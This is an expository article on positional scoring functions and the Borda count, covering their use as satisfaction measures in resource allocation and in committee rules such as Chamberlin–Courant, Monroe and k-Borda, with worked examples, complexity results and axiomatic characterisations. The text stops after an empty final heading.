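# Positional scoring functions and the Borda count as measures of satisfaction in resource allocation and committee selection

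## From a rank to a satisfaction score

A positional scoring function gives a number to each place in a ranking. If someone ranks four films, the first might get three points, the second two, the third one and the last none. Each place gets the same points in everyone's ranking. The version with equal steps between neighbouring places is the Borda count, named after the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in 1770 for electing one person. The candidate with the most points in total wins. Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues (2017) note in *Multiwinner Voting*, a survey of committee elections, that very similar rules pick the winners of the Eurovision Song Contest and of ski-jumping competitions.

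Positional scores can also represent how satisfied people are with what they get. A ranking records which of two outcomes a person prefers, but not by how much. Yet assigning employees to a handful of training courses, or choosing a committee to represent an electorate, requires comparing one person's gain with another's. Positional scoring makes this comparison using only the rankings, but it relies on strong assumptions, chiefly that a second choice is worth the same to everyone. Economists and computer scientists have nonetheless built a large theory on such scores, covering shared facilities, elected committees and the division of goods.

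### Rankings and scores

Suppose n agents each rank m alternatives. In an election, the agents are voters and the alternatives are candidates; elsewhere, the agents may be employees and the alternatives sport classes. Every ranking is complete and has no ties, so each alternative holds exactly one place, from 1 (best) to m (worst). A positional scoring function α assigns a number α(i) to each place i, and the same α applies to every agent.

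*Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* (Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2013) uses positional scoring functions in two forms. A satisfaction score falls with every step down the ranking and reaches 0 at the last place, while a dissatisfaction score starts at 0 at the first place and rises with every step down. With m alternatives, the Borda satisfaction score for place i is m − i, the number of alternatives the agent ranks below the one it receives. The Borda dissatisfaction score is i − 1, the number it ranks above. The two scores always add up to m − 1.

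Several other functions serve as points of comparison. With four alternatives they look like this:

| Function | 1st place | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda satisfaction, m − i | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda dissatisfaction, i − 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Plurality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2-approval | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lexicographic | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Plurality counts only first choices. Under t-approval, an agent gets one point if its alternative is among its top t and no points otherwise, so the agent is either satisfied or not. The entries of the lexicographic vector double with each step up, so each place is worth more than all the lower places together (8 against 4 + 2 + 1). This matters most when an agent receives several goods, because no set of lower-ranked goods can make up for losing a higher-ranked one. Subtracting 1 from each entry gives last place a score of 0 and makes the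 vector a satisfaction score in the sense above.

Plurality and t-approval do not fit that sense once there are three or more alternatives, because they give some adjacent ranks the same score. Baumeister, Bouveret and colleagues include them in *Axiomatic and Computational Aspects of Scoring Allocation Rules for Indivisible Goods*, where a scoring vector may consist of any nonnegative weights that never increase from one place to the next. This difference is easy to overlook when reading theorems. For example, a result that Skowron and his co-authors prove for every dissatisfaction score does not, as it stands, cover approval.

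A further condition in their model links the scores for ballots of different lengths. When an alternative is added to the ballot, first place gets a new, higher satisfaction score, and the places below it, counted from the bottom, keep their old scores. Dissatisfaction scores are fixed from the top, so a third choice is as disappointing among five alternatives as among fifty. Borda's scores meet both conditions. Up to a change of unit, they are the only scores that do so when dissatisfaction is defined as the satisfaction an agent loses by not getting its first choice. Under that definition, the step between two neighbouring places must depend only on their distance from the bottom and also only on their distance from the top, for ballots of every length, so all steps must be equal. With the lexicographic vector, the loss from getting a third choice instead of a first depends on the length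 of the ballot.

### Borda's argument for equal steps

Borda's *On elections by ballot* begins with a fault in plurality voting. He presented the memoir to the French Academy of Sciences in June 1770, and the Academy printed it in 1784. In his example, 8 of 21 electors put A first, 7 put B first and 6 put C first. A wins because the other 13 electors split their votes between B and C, although all 13 prefer both B and C to A. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

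Borda's remedy was a ballot on which each elector ranks all the candidates, and he then had to decide how much each place is worth. If an elector ranks A first, B second and C third, nothing on the ballot shows whether B is closer to A or to C, so Borda reasoned that the step from C to B must count the same as the step from B to A. Since the electors are equals, a given place must also have the same value on every ballot. If last place is worth a and each step up adds b, the places are worth a, a + b, a + 2b and so on, and the choice of a and b does not affect who wins. With both set to 1, the full rankings in his example give A 37 points, B 42 and C 47, the reverse of the plurality order.

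The political scientist Alfred de Grazia, who translated the memoir, objected in *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System* (1953) that having no reason to place B nearer to one end does not show that B stands in the middle. He added that the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary, had already pointed out that other weights were possible. The objection seems right, and it is more serious when the points stand for satisfaction than when they just pick a winner, because a sum of satisfactions is meaningful only if the steps between ranks are meaningful too.

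Borda also derived the scores in a second way, which requires no claim about the distances between ranks. If electors voted separately on each pair of candidates, the candidate an elector ranked first out of three would get that elector's vote in two contests, the second in one, and the third in none. Summed over all electors, the votes come to 16 for A, 21 for B and 26 for C, each 21 less than the earlier total. Someone who rejects equal steps can therefore still accept m − i as the number of comparisons won, but this alone does not justify treating it as an amount of well-being. De Grazia doubted that the two procedures would match in practice, because a series of two-way votes would invite deals that a single ranked ballot does not, but this objection concerns voters' behaviour and does not affect the arithmetic.

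The Academy used Borda's principles for a time to elect its own officers. According to De Grazia, the method fell out of use after Napoleon Bonaparte, presiding over a section of the Institute, attacked it and a committee recommended another method. Axiomatic arguments for equal steps between ranks came much later.

### Sharing alternatives under capacity limits

An election by Borda's method gives everybody the same winner. In many problems, agents can receive different items, but only a few of the possible items will be available. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2012), in *Fully Proportional Representation as Resource Allocation*, an earlier version of the 2013 work, describe a company that wants to offer its employees free sport classes. Each employee ranks the classes. Each class has a limited number of places and a cost to open, and the company has a budget. It must decide which classes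 to open and which employees to assign to each.

The 2013 version drops the costs and puts a plain limit, K, on how many alternatives may be in use. An assignment Φ then gives every agent exactly one alternative, subject to two conditions:

- the agents together use at most K different alternatives;
- no alternative x serves more agents than its capacity, cap(x).

Several agents can share an alternative, whereas an item sold at auction goes to a single buyer. The model also assumes that agents do not mind how many others share their alternative, as long as its capacity is not exceeded. Skowron and colleagues mention a more general problem, group activity selection, which drops this assumption. For example, a conference guest may want to go to the wine tasting only if at most ten people come, and otherwise prefer a bus tour. Facility location is also closely related to the allocation model.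 A city picks sites for a fixed number of facilities, and each customer travels to one of them. Unlike the allocation model, facility location includes building costs and uses real distances instead of ranks.

What makes one assignment better than another? Write pos(j, Φ) for the place that agent j's assigned alternative holds in j's own ranking. The model allows four objectives:

| | Utilitarian (sum over all agents) | Egalitarian (worst-off agent) |
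|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction score γ | maximise Σ γ(pos(j, Φ)) | maximise min γ(pos(j, Φ)) |
| Dissatisfaction score β | minimise Σ β(pos(j, Φ)) | minimise max β(pos(j, Φ)) |

With Borda scores, maximising total satisfaction and minimising total dissatisfaction give the same best assignments. Each agent's satisfaction and dissatisfaction add up to m − 1, so the two totals add up to n(m − 1), and whatever maximises one minimises the other. The same equivalence holds when only the worst-off agent counts. Switching from the total to the worst-off agent can change the best assignment considerably, because large gains for many agents can outweigh a very bad result for one agent in the total but not in the minimum. Skowron and colleagues warn that satisfaction and dissatisfaction are no longer equivalent measures when one accepts an assignment that is only close to the best.

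### Chamberlin–Courant, Monroe and k-Borda

Two particular choices of capacity turn this allocation problem into two established rules for electing a committee of K members.

If every alternative has capacity n, the capacity limits never bind, because there are only n agents. Each agent then gets whichever of the K chosen alternatives it ranks highest. The Chamberlin–Courant rule chooses the K alternatives that maximize total satisfaction under this assignment.

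If every alternative has capacity n/K, where K divides n, then K alternatives together have room for exactly n agents, so all K must be used and filled. This gives the Monroe rule, in which every committee member represents the same number of voters, and some voters may have to accept a representative they like less than another member of the same committee. If K does not divide n, each member represents n/K voters rounded up or down, as in the definition used in *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025).

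The two rules came from political science, and their inventors had parliaments in mind. Chamberlin and Courant (1983), in *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions*, described their method as "a variant of the Borda rule" and wanted a parliament to be representative in its debates as well as its votes. A thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, *Proportional representation: fair to the voter?*, reconstructs their reasoning, which takes direct democracy as the ideal. At a meeting of all citizens, a view needs to be put only once, because people who agree with the speaker can keep silent. In a parliament's debates, a voter therefore needs one member who will speak for her, and Chamberlin and Courant asked how well that member represents her, not how well the whole committee does. Two committees in which the voter has the same favourite are equally good for her, whoever fills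 the other seats.

When the members make decisions, one may speak for 780 voters and another for 220, yet with one vote each they could tie. Chamberlin and Courant therefore gave each member as many votes in parliament as he or she has voters. The thesis accepts most of this but expresses doubt that exactly one representative can stand for all of a voter's interests, a fair concern about any score based only on the best-placed member.

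Burt Monroe's 1995 paper "Fully Proportional Representation" supposes that each voter would suffer some amount of misrepresentation with each candidate as representative. His aim, quoted in Electowiki's *Monroe's method*, was to find the representatives, "each associated with an equally sized constituency", for which total misrepresentation is smallest. Voters' preferences define these constituencies, whereas ordinary districts are drawn on a map. Since nobody can observe misrepresentation directly, Monroe used rank in its place, with 1 for a first choice, 2 for a second, and so on. This is Borda's dissatisfaction score plus 1 for every voter, and the extra n points in the total do not affect the result. Potthoff and Brams (1998), in *Proportional Representation*, extended the scheme to approval votes and other ballot information, and used integer programming (optimisation over whole-number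 variables) to find the winners.

A third rule, k-Borda, involves no representatives. It elects the k candidates with the highest Borda totals, where k is the number of seats. *Allocation Proportionality of OWA--Based Committee Scoring Rules* (2026) defines it equivalently as choosing the committee whose members' Borda scores have the largest sum. Suppose a voter ranks the members of a committee at places i₁, i₂, …, iₖ, from best to worst. This voter gives the committee (m − i₁) + (m − i₂) + … + (m − iₖ) points under k-Borda, but only m − i₁ under Chamberlin–Courant. Both are committee scoring rules, meaning that a voter's points for a committee depend only on the places its members hold in that voter's ranking, and the committee with the highest total wins. Monroe's rule is not a committee scoring rule, because each member can represent only a limited number of voters. Which member represents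 a voter therefore depends on the other voters too, so the voter's own ranking does not determine how many points he or she adds.

With a single seat, all three rules reduce to the ordinary Borda count.

The definitions assume complete ballots, but voters often rank only a few candidates, which leaves the others without a definite position. *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026) handles this by defining an optimistic and a pessimistic version of each of the three rules, which differ only on partial ballots.

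### Six voters and two seats

A small election shows how far the three rules can diverge on the same rankings and points. Six voters fill two seats from four candidates. Five voters rank the candidates a, b, c, d, and the sixth ranks them d, c, b, a.

Candidate a gets 3 Borda points from each of the five voters in the majority and none from the sixth voter, for a total of 15. Candidate b gets 5 × 2 + 1 = 11, c gets 5 × 1 + 2 = 7, and d gets 3, all from the sixth voter. So k-Borda elects {a, b}, the majority's two favorite candidates.

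Chamberlin–Courant counts only each voter's favorite member of the committee. With {a, d}, the five voters are represented by a and the sixth by d. All six get their first choice, so total satisfaction is 6 × 3 = 18, the maximum possible. With {a, b}, the five are still represented by a, so b adds nothing to their satisfaction, and the sixth voter gets only 1 point from b. The total is 16, so Chamberlin–Courant elects {a, d}.

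Monroe's rule requires each member to represent three voters. In {a, d}, candidate a can represent three of the five voters and earn 9 points. Candidate d represents the sixth voter for 3 points and must also represent the remaining two, who rank d last and add nothing. The total drops to 12. In {a, b}, candidate a again represents three of the five for 9 points, while b represents the other two for 2 points each and the sixth voter for 1. The total is 14, so Monroe's rule elects {a, b}.

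| Committee | k-Borda | Chamberlin–Courant | Monroe |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | **26** | 16 | **14** |
| {a, c} | 22 | 17 | 13 |
| {a, d} | 18 | **18** | 12 |
| {b, c} | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| {b, d} | 14 | 13 | 9 |
| {c, d} | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Among the committees that contain a, Monroe's order is the reverse of Chamberlin–Courant's, because the candidate who best serves the lone dissenter is the worst partner for a when that partner must also represent two members of the majority. Both results are defensible. Chamberlin–Courant gives one voter in six half the seats, so its inventors wanted weighted votes, with a casting five votes in the committee and d casting one. Under Monroe's rule, the members can vote as equals, but the sixth voter is represented by a third choice.

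The egalitarian objective maximizes the score of the worst-off voter. With no limit on how many voters a member represents, {a, d} is still best, since its worst-off voter has 3 points. Under Monroe's equal constituencies, {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} tie, because the worst-off voter in each gets 1 point. Comparing only the minimum scores does not distinguish a committee with a total of 14 points from one with a total of 10.

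Although k-Borda and Monroe agree in this election, they can elect different committees, and the candidate with the highest Borda total can fail to win a seat. Faliszewski and colleagues give an election with six voters and five candidates, also for two seats, in which candidate b has the highest Borda total, 17, and c comes second with 14. k-Borda elects these two. Chamberlin–Courant elects a and c instead, because every voter ranks a or c first or second, while b is a good second or third choice for nearly everyone. Since a and c represent three voters each, the assignment meets Monroe's condition, and Monroe's rule elects {a, c} too.

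### Hard problems and approximate answers

With four candidates and two seats there are six possible committees, which can all be checked by hand in a few minutes, but with 100 candidates and 10 seats there are about 17 trillion. The number of committees doesn't matter for k-Borda, since one only has to add up each candidate's points and sort the candidates. This doesn't work for Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe, because a candidate's value depends on who else is on the committee.

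An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. This is usually what "fast" means in practice. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly given a solution. NP includes thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems, many of which have no known fast algorithm. NP-hardness is therefore strong evidence that no fast algorithm solves every case exactly. It isn't proof, because nobody knows whether P (the problems that fast algorithms can solve) equals NP. Because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, particular elections, or elections with special structure, may still be easy to solve.

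One response is to accept a result that may fall short of the best, with a guaranteed limit on the shortfall, expressed as an approximation ratio. An algorithm for total satisfaction has ratio r, with r at most 1, if on every input it achieves at least r times the greatest possible total. An algorithm for total dissatisfaction has ratio r, with r at least 1, if on every input its total is at most r times the smallest possible. In the six-voter election, {a, b} has 16 of the possible 18 points under Chamberlin–Courant, or about 89%. The same committee has a dissatisfaction of 2 and the best committee has 0, so an algorithm that returned {a, b} would have no finite ratio for dissatisfaction.

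Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko warned of this difference between approximating satisfaction and approximating dissatisfaction. An algorithm with ratio 1/2 for satisfaction may give every voter a candidate from the middle of the ballot even when some committee would give everyone a first choice. An algorithm with ratio 2 for dissatisfaction would have to find that perfect committee, because its dissatisfaction is zero and twice zero is zero. The guarantee also depends on where the scale begins. The value of last place doesn't affect who wins, so Borda could call it arbitrary. But if last place is worth 1 point instead of 0, the totals of 16 and 18 become 22 and 24, and the same committee goes from 89% of the best total to 92%. The definition of a satisfaction score keeps such percentages comparable by setting the value of last place to 0.

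A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) is usually the best one can hope for when a problem is NP-hard. It is a family of polynomial-time algorithms, one for each margin of error ε above 0, such as 5% or 1%. Each algorithm reaches at least 1 − ε of the greatest possible satisfaction. The running time may rise steeply as ε shrinks, so the scheme can be slow at the precision someone needs.

Another approach is to keep the exact answer and look for a feature of the input that is small in practice, such as the number of voters, candidates or seats. Call this number k, and let s be the size of the whole input. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in f(k) steps times a power of s that does not depend on k, where f can grow arbitrarily fast. With k = 10 and s = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × s steps needs about a million steps. One that takes sᵏ steps needs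 10³⁰, which is far too many to run, even though sᵏ is also polynomial in s for any fixed k. Trying every committee has this second kind of running time when k is the number of seats.

Vertex Cover and Set Cover differ in how many options a search must try at each step. In Vertex Cover, a town wants to place K guards at street corners so that every street has a guard at one end or the other. Each unguarded street needs a guard at one of its two ends, so the search has two options at each step and at most 2ᴷ combinations after K steps. This makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable in K. In Set Cover, the general version, the task is to choose K sets from a given collection that together contain every element. An uncovered element may lie in hundreds of sets, so the number of options at each step no longer has a small bound. Choosing K candidates so that every voter finds at least one acceptable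 is a Set Cover problem.

Complexity theorists sort problems that seem to resist fixed-parameter algorithms into a series of classes, W[1], W[2] and so on, each of which contains the one before. The class FPT of fixed-parameter tractable problems lies inside W[1]. Set Cover with parameter K is complete for W[2], meaning that it belongs to W[2] and is as hard as any problem there, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. Skowron and colleagues considered it unlikely that FPT equals W[1], and still less likely that it equals W[2]. A proof that a rule is W[2]-hard in the number of seats is therefore evidence that the rule is hard to compute even for small committees, provided that FPT and W[2] differ, just as NP-hardness is evidence against a fast exact algorithm in general, provided that P and NP differ.

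## Axioms behind positional scores and the Borda count

Borda justified equal steps by arguing that a ballot doesn't show the distances between candidates. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences, later began with axioms, which are properties that a voting rule should have. They prove which rules satisfy all the axioms in a given set. The axioms may be wrong, but anyone who rejects those rules must reject at least one axiom. The theorems below concern rules that rank alternatives or pick one winner. Rules for choosing committees or allocating bundles of goods need further axioms.

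### Why add points at all?

The central theorem, due to Smith (1973) and Young (1975), uses four axioms:

- Anonymity: the result depends only on how many voters submit each ranking, and not on who they are.
- Neutrality: if the alternatives swap names on every ballot, they swap names in the result and nothing else changes.
- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters each place x at least as high as y, so does the merged group. If one of the two places x strictly higher, the merged group does as well.
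- Continuity: if one group places x at least as high as y and another places y strictly higher, then enough copies of the second group outweigh the first.

A rule satisfies all four axioms exactly when it is a scoring rule, meaning that it assigns points s₁, s₂, …, sₘ to the m places and ranks alternatives by their totals. Smith and Young proved this for rankings, and Young also proved a version for rules that only select winners.

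Totals satisfy consistency because leads add up. If x leads y by 40 points to 35 in one town and by 22 to 20 in another, it leads by 62 to 55 in both together. The converse is harder to prove, and *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules* (Merlin, 2003) presents Young's proof of it geometrically. Anonymity reduces an election to a list of counts, one for each of the m! possible rankings, so every election is a point in a space with m! coordinates. Consistency implies that copying a whole electorate doesn't change the result, so only proportions matter. It also implies that the elections in which x finishes at least as high as y form a convex region, because merging two such elections gives another. The same holds for the elections in which y finishes at least as high as x. Two convex regions that together fill the space can meet only along a flat boundary, which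 has a linear equation. Each ballot therefore adds a fixed weight to the comparison between x and y, and the sign of the total decides it. By neutrality, the weight depends only on the places i and j that x and y hold on the ballot. Since the results must form a ranking without cycles, this weight must have the form sᵢ − sⱼ. Continuity ensures that elections on the boundary are ties.

Without continuity, a second scoring rule may break the ties left by the first. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) gives the example of choosing the candidate with the highest Borda score among tied plurality winners. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) uses the same four axioms to extend the theorem to voters who leave some pairs of alternatives unranked.

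None of the four axioms requires a better place to earn more points. A rule that gives the most points for last place satisfies them all, as does one that gives every place 0 points and so always produces a tie. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2018), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules*, point out that ensuring scores never rise as the place gets worse requires an extra Pareto-type axiom, which says that if everybody prefers x to y, then x may not finish below y.

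The axioms exclude the egalitarian objective. Suppose one voter ranks y last, and everyone else ranks y first and x second. The egalitarian objective places x above y however many voters join the majority, which violates continuity. Someone who thinks one person's very bad result should outweigh any number of small gains will reject continuity, so the theorem gives them no reason to add up scores.

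Another argument for adding makes no reference to merged electorates. Fujishige and Nakada (2026), in *Scoring Rules as Least-Squares Estimators*, write each ballot as a vector pᵢ that lists the points it gives to each alternative, and look for the single vector v that lies closest to all n ballots. If closeness means a small sum of squared distances, then

Σ ‖v − pᵢ‖² = n ‖v − p̄‖² + a constant,

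where p̄ is the average of the ballots. The best v is therefore p̄ itself, and ranking alternatives by their average points is the same as ranking them by their totals. In the six-voter election with candidates a, b, c and d, the Borda averages are 2.5, 1.83, 1.17 and 0.5. The result holds for every scoring rule, so it cannot favour Borda's points over others, and it depends on squaring. With absolute distances, the best v would consist of medians, which ignore how far the extreme ballots lie from the middle. The average also "estimates" a hidden truth only if one adds assumptions about how ballots arise. Without them it is a compromise among the ballots.

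### From scoring rules to Borda

Young gave axioms for the Borda count in 1974. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, restate them for full rankings, a version that Nitzan and Rubinstein proved in 1981. The four axioms are neutrality, consistency, faithfulness and cancellation. Faithfulness requires that when there is only one voter, the result is that voter's ranking. Cancellation requires that if every pair of alternatives ties in a head-to-head vote, all alternatives tie in the result.

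The list omits anonymity because the other axioms imply it. Let P and Q be two electorates with the same margin in every head-to-head vote, and let R be a third electorate whose ballots are P's reversed. When P and R are combined, every pair ties, so by cancellation all the alternatives tie. The same is true of Q and R combined. By consistency, adding a completely tied group to an electorate doesn't change its result. All three electorates together must therefore give Q's result, because they are Q plus the tied group P and R, and also P's result, because they are P plus the tied group Q and R. So P and Q have the same result, which means the result depends only on the margins, and these don't depend on who cast which ballot.

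An example with two voters shows how this requirement constrains the points. If one voter ranks a, b, c and the other ranks c, b, a, each pair ties 1–1, so all three candidates must tie. Candidates a and c each get s₁ + s₃ points and b gets 2s₂, so second place must be worth the average of first and last.

Now suppose there are more candidates, and one voter ranks x first and y second while another ranks y second to last and x last. If both voters swap x and y, no margin changes. But x loses the difference in score between the first two places and gains the difference between the last two. If these steps were unequal, enough such swaps would change the result of a close election although all margins stayed the same. The same argument applies to any two steps, so all steps are equal, and faithfulness ensures that higher places score more.

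This answers De Grazia's objection that ignorance about distances does not put B in the middle, but only for someone who accepts cancellation. If 50 voters rank a, b, c and 50 rank c, b, a, cancellation requires a three-way tie between the extremes, a and c, and the compromise, b. An egalitarian would prefer b because no voter ranks it last, while plurality puts b last because it has no first places. Egalitarians and supporters of plurality would both have to reject cancellation, and it isn't obvious that they would be wrong.

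### Borda scores as pairwise votes

Borda's second derivation, from separate votes on each pair of candidates, shows why margins matter, and it works for any number of alternatives. Write N(x, y) for the number of voters who prefer x to y. Each voter gives x one point for every alternative ranked below it, so adding up over all voters first, and then over x's opponents, gives

B(x) = Σ N(x, y), summed over all y other than x.

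An alternative's Borda score is thus the total number of pairwise preferences in its favour. In the six-voter election, where five voters rank a, b, c, d and one ranks d, c, b, a, the counts are as follows.

| | over a | over b | over c | over d | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| b | 1 | – | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| c | 1 | 1 | – | 5 | 7 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 3 |

Each of the n voters contributes one preference per pair of alternatives, so the average score is n(m − 1)/2, which is 9 here. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. It gets more than n/2 preferences against each of its m − 1 opponents, so its Borda score is above the average and it cannot finish last. Similarly, a Condorcet loser, which loses to every other alternative, scores below the average and cannot finish first.

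Plurality can elect a Condorcet loser, as it did in Borda's 21-elector example, where candidate A won despite losing 13–8 to each rival. Fishburn and Gehrlein showed in 1976 that Borda's is the only scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, ask whether the other rules can be ordered by how well they avoid electing one. With three candidates, let first place be worth 1, second place s and last place 0, so that Borda has s = 0.5. The paper cites calculations by Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes for 101 voters. When a Condorcet loser exists, plurality (s = 0) elects it with probability 0.047. The probability falls to 0.005 at s = 0.3, 0.001 at s = 0.4 and 0 at s = 0.5, then rises to 0.045 at s = 1.

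Doi and Nakamura say that one rule dominates another if the elections in which it selects a Condorcet loser are a proper subset of those in which the other does. Borda dominates every other scoring rule, and they prove that, with three or more alternatives, no scoring rule except Borda dominates another. Even a rule close to Borda therefore does not dominate a more distant one.

In their construction for one case, two voters rank y, x, z, two rank z, x, y, and one ranks y, z, x. Candidate x loses 3–2 to both rivals in pairwise votes. At s = 0.9, x still wins, with 3.6 points from its four second places against 3 for y. At s = 0.6, x has only 2.4 points and y wins. In other elections, the rule with s = 0.6 fails and the one with s = 0.9 does not. So a rule with s = 0.499 is not safer than plurality in every election, although it fails far less often. For somebody choosing a rule, how often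 each rule fails seems more useful than whether one dominates another, but Borda comes first on both counts.

### Maskin's weaker independence condition

Kenneth Arrow proved in his 1951 impossibility theorem that, with three or more alternatives, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a social ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, avoiding a dictator, and satisfying independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). IIA requires that the social order of x and y depend only on how each voter orders those two.

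Borda's rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024, *Journal of Political Economy*) gives an example that works with 100 voters. In the first election, 45 voters rank x, z, y and 55 rank y, x, z. With 2, 1 and 0 points, x wins with 145 to 110 for y and 45 for z. In the second election, the 45 voters move z to the bottom and rank x, y, z. Now y beats x by 155 to 145, although no voter has changed how they rank x against y.

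Maskin thinks IIA is too strong here, because z's position in a voter's ranking carries information about the strength of the voter's preference between x and y. Suppose an observer knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the three alternatives, so every way of matching a voter's three utilities to x, y and z is equally likely. If the voter ranks z between x and y, the gap between x and y is the gap between the voter's highest and lowest utilities. If the voter ranks z first or last, x and y are adjacent in the ranking, and the gap between them is smaller on average.

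His modified condition, MIIA, therefore applies only when each voter ranks x and y in the same order in both elections, with the same number of alternatives between them. Borda satisfies it because each voter then adds the same difference in points. Plurality violates it in Maskin's imagined 2016 Republican primary, where 40% rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If the last group moved Rubio to the bottom, Kasich would win, yet no voter would have changed the order of Kasich and Trump or the number of candidates between them. MIIA still rules out this kind of vote splitting.

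The theorem states that Borda's is the only continuous rule that accepts all possible rankings and satisfies MIIA, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and ranking consistency. Positive responsiveness requires that raising x relative to y never hurts x against y, and that it breaks a tie in x's favour. Ranking consistency resembles Young's axiom but is weaker. It requires that if several groups arrive at the same strict ranking, its top alternative stays on top when they merge. Instant runoff voting and nearly every other method in the literature satisfy ranking consistency, so MIIA is the axiom that distinguishes Borda from the other standard methods.

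A special case shows the main idea of the proof. Allow only the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. If a third of the voters hold each, anonymity and neutrality force a tie by symmetry. The first and third rankings place x one place above y, and the second places y two places above x. By MIIA, only these gaps matter in comparing x and y, so the two tie whenever two thirds of the voters hold the first or third ranking, in any proportion. By positive responsiveness, x beats y if that share is larger and loses to y if it is smaller. Two voters who rank x one place above y therefore balance one who ranks y two places above x, so the rule is the Borda count.

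Ranking consistency looks harmless, but the theorem fails without it. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy the other conditions and are not Borda's. Let p₂ and p₁ be the shares of voters who rank x two places and one place above y, and q₂ and q₁ the shares who rank y above x by the same distances. Borda places x above y when

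(2p₂ − q₁) + (p₁ − 2q₂) > 0.

One of Gendler's rules, which Maskin reports, uses instead

(6 + p₂ + q₁)(2p₂ − q₁) + (6 + p₁ + q₂)(p₁ − 2q₂) > 0.

The two brackets from Borda's formula now carry weights that vary between 6 and 7, so the rules disagree only in close elections.

Maskin's proof also relies on a continuum of voters, in which groups are measured as shares of the electorate rather than counted, and he left the finite case open. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, settled it by replacing continuity with an axiom that fits whole numbers of voters and limits how much a small change in preferences can affect the result.

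The utility argument shows that a two-place gap in rank means a larger average difference in utility than a one-place gap, but not that the difference is twice as large. The factor of two comes from symmetry among voters and alternatives. Maskin notes that none of his axioms refers to comparisons between people. The theorem is a strong reason to rank alternatives by Borda's method, but whether satisfaction falls in equal steps is a separate, largely empirical question.

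### Missing the majority's favourite

In Maskin's first election, 55 of 100 voters rank y first, but the Borda count elects x. Followers of Condorcet reject the Borda count for this reason. Assigning different points to the positions does not solve the problem, since *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* shows that every scoring rule fails to elect a Condorcet winner in some election with at most five voters. Together with Young's theorem, this implies that any anonymous, neutral and continuous rule that always elects the Condorcet winner violates consistency.

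Borda's defenders reply that x is nobody's last choice, while 45 voters rank y last, so the minority appears to care more. Nitzan and Nitzan try to weigh the two considerations in their working paper *Balancing Democracy*. When majority rule and the Borda count disagree, they penalize majority rule by the Borda winner's lead in points divided by its total points, and they penalize Borda by the majority's lead in votes divided by the size of the majority. In one of their examples, three voters have the rankings yzwx, xyzw and zywx, from best to worst. Two of the three prefer w to x, but x has 3 Borda points to w's 2. The penalty is (3 − 2)/3 = 1/3 for majority rule and (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2 for Borda.

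They find that majority rule has a smaller loss than Borda, on average over possible elections. This is weak evidence for majority rule, because the method treats a lost share of points as equally bad as a lost share of voters. The lost share of points, like an approximation ratio, also depends on the value of last place. It would fall from a third to a sixth if last place were worth 1 point instead of 0. The method also ranks plurality above majority rule, even though plurality can elect a Condorcet loser.

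A second reply uses Borda scores to eliminate alternatives in rounds. Baldwin's rule removes the alternative with the lowest score, recomputes the scores among the rest and repeats. Nanson's rule removes every alternative that scores at or below the average in each round. A Condorcet winner beats all the remaining alternatives in every round, so it scores above the average each time and survives to the end. Smith showed that among elimination procedures based on scores, only those using Borda's points are certain to keep a Condorcet winner. The University of Melbourne has used such rules. The city of Marquette, Michigan, also did so until 1933, when it repealed the ordinance because the count was laborious.

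Goto and Nakada define a family of these recursive Borda rules and prove that none of them satisfies consistency. In their example, three of six voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a, and one ranks c, a, b. The Borda scores are 7, 7 and 4, so c drops out, and a then beats b by 4–2. Now add twelve voters, four each with b, a, c; c, b, a; and a, c, b. Among these twelve, all three candidates have 12 points. In the merged electorate c again drops out, but b now beats a by 10–8. The added voters reverse the result despite their tied Borda scores because they prefer b to a by 8–4, and only that comparison counts once c is gone.

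Goto and Nakada respond by requiring consistency only for the decision about whom to eliminate in the current round. They derive their main class of recursive rules from this and other weakened versions of Young's axioms. This compromise is attractive for electing one person but less suited to measuring satisfaction, because the points change with every elimination and there is no single total that the winner maximises.

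### Irrelevant alternatives and strategic ballots

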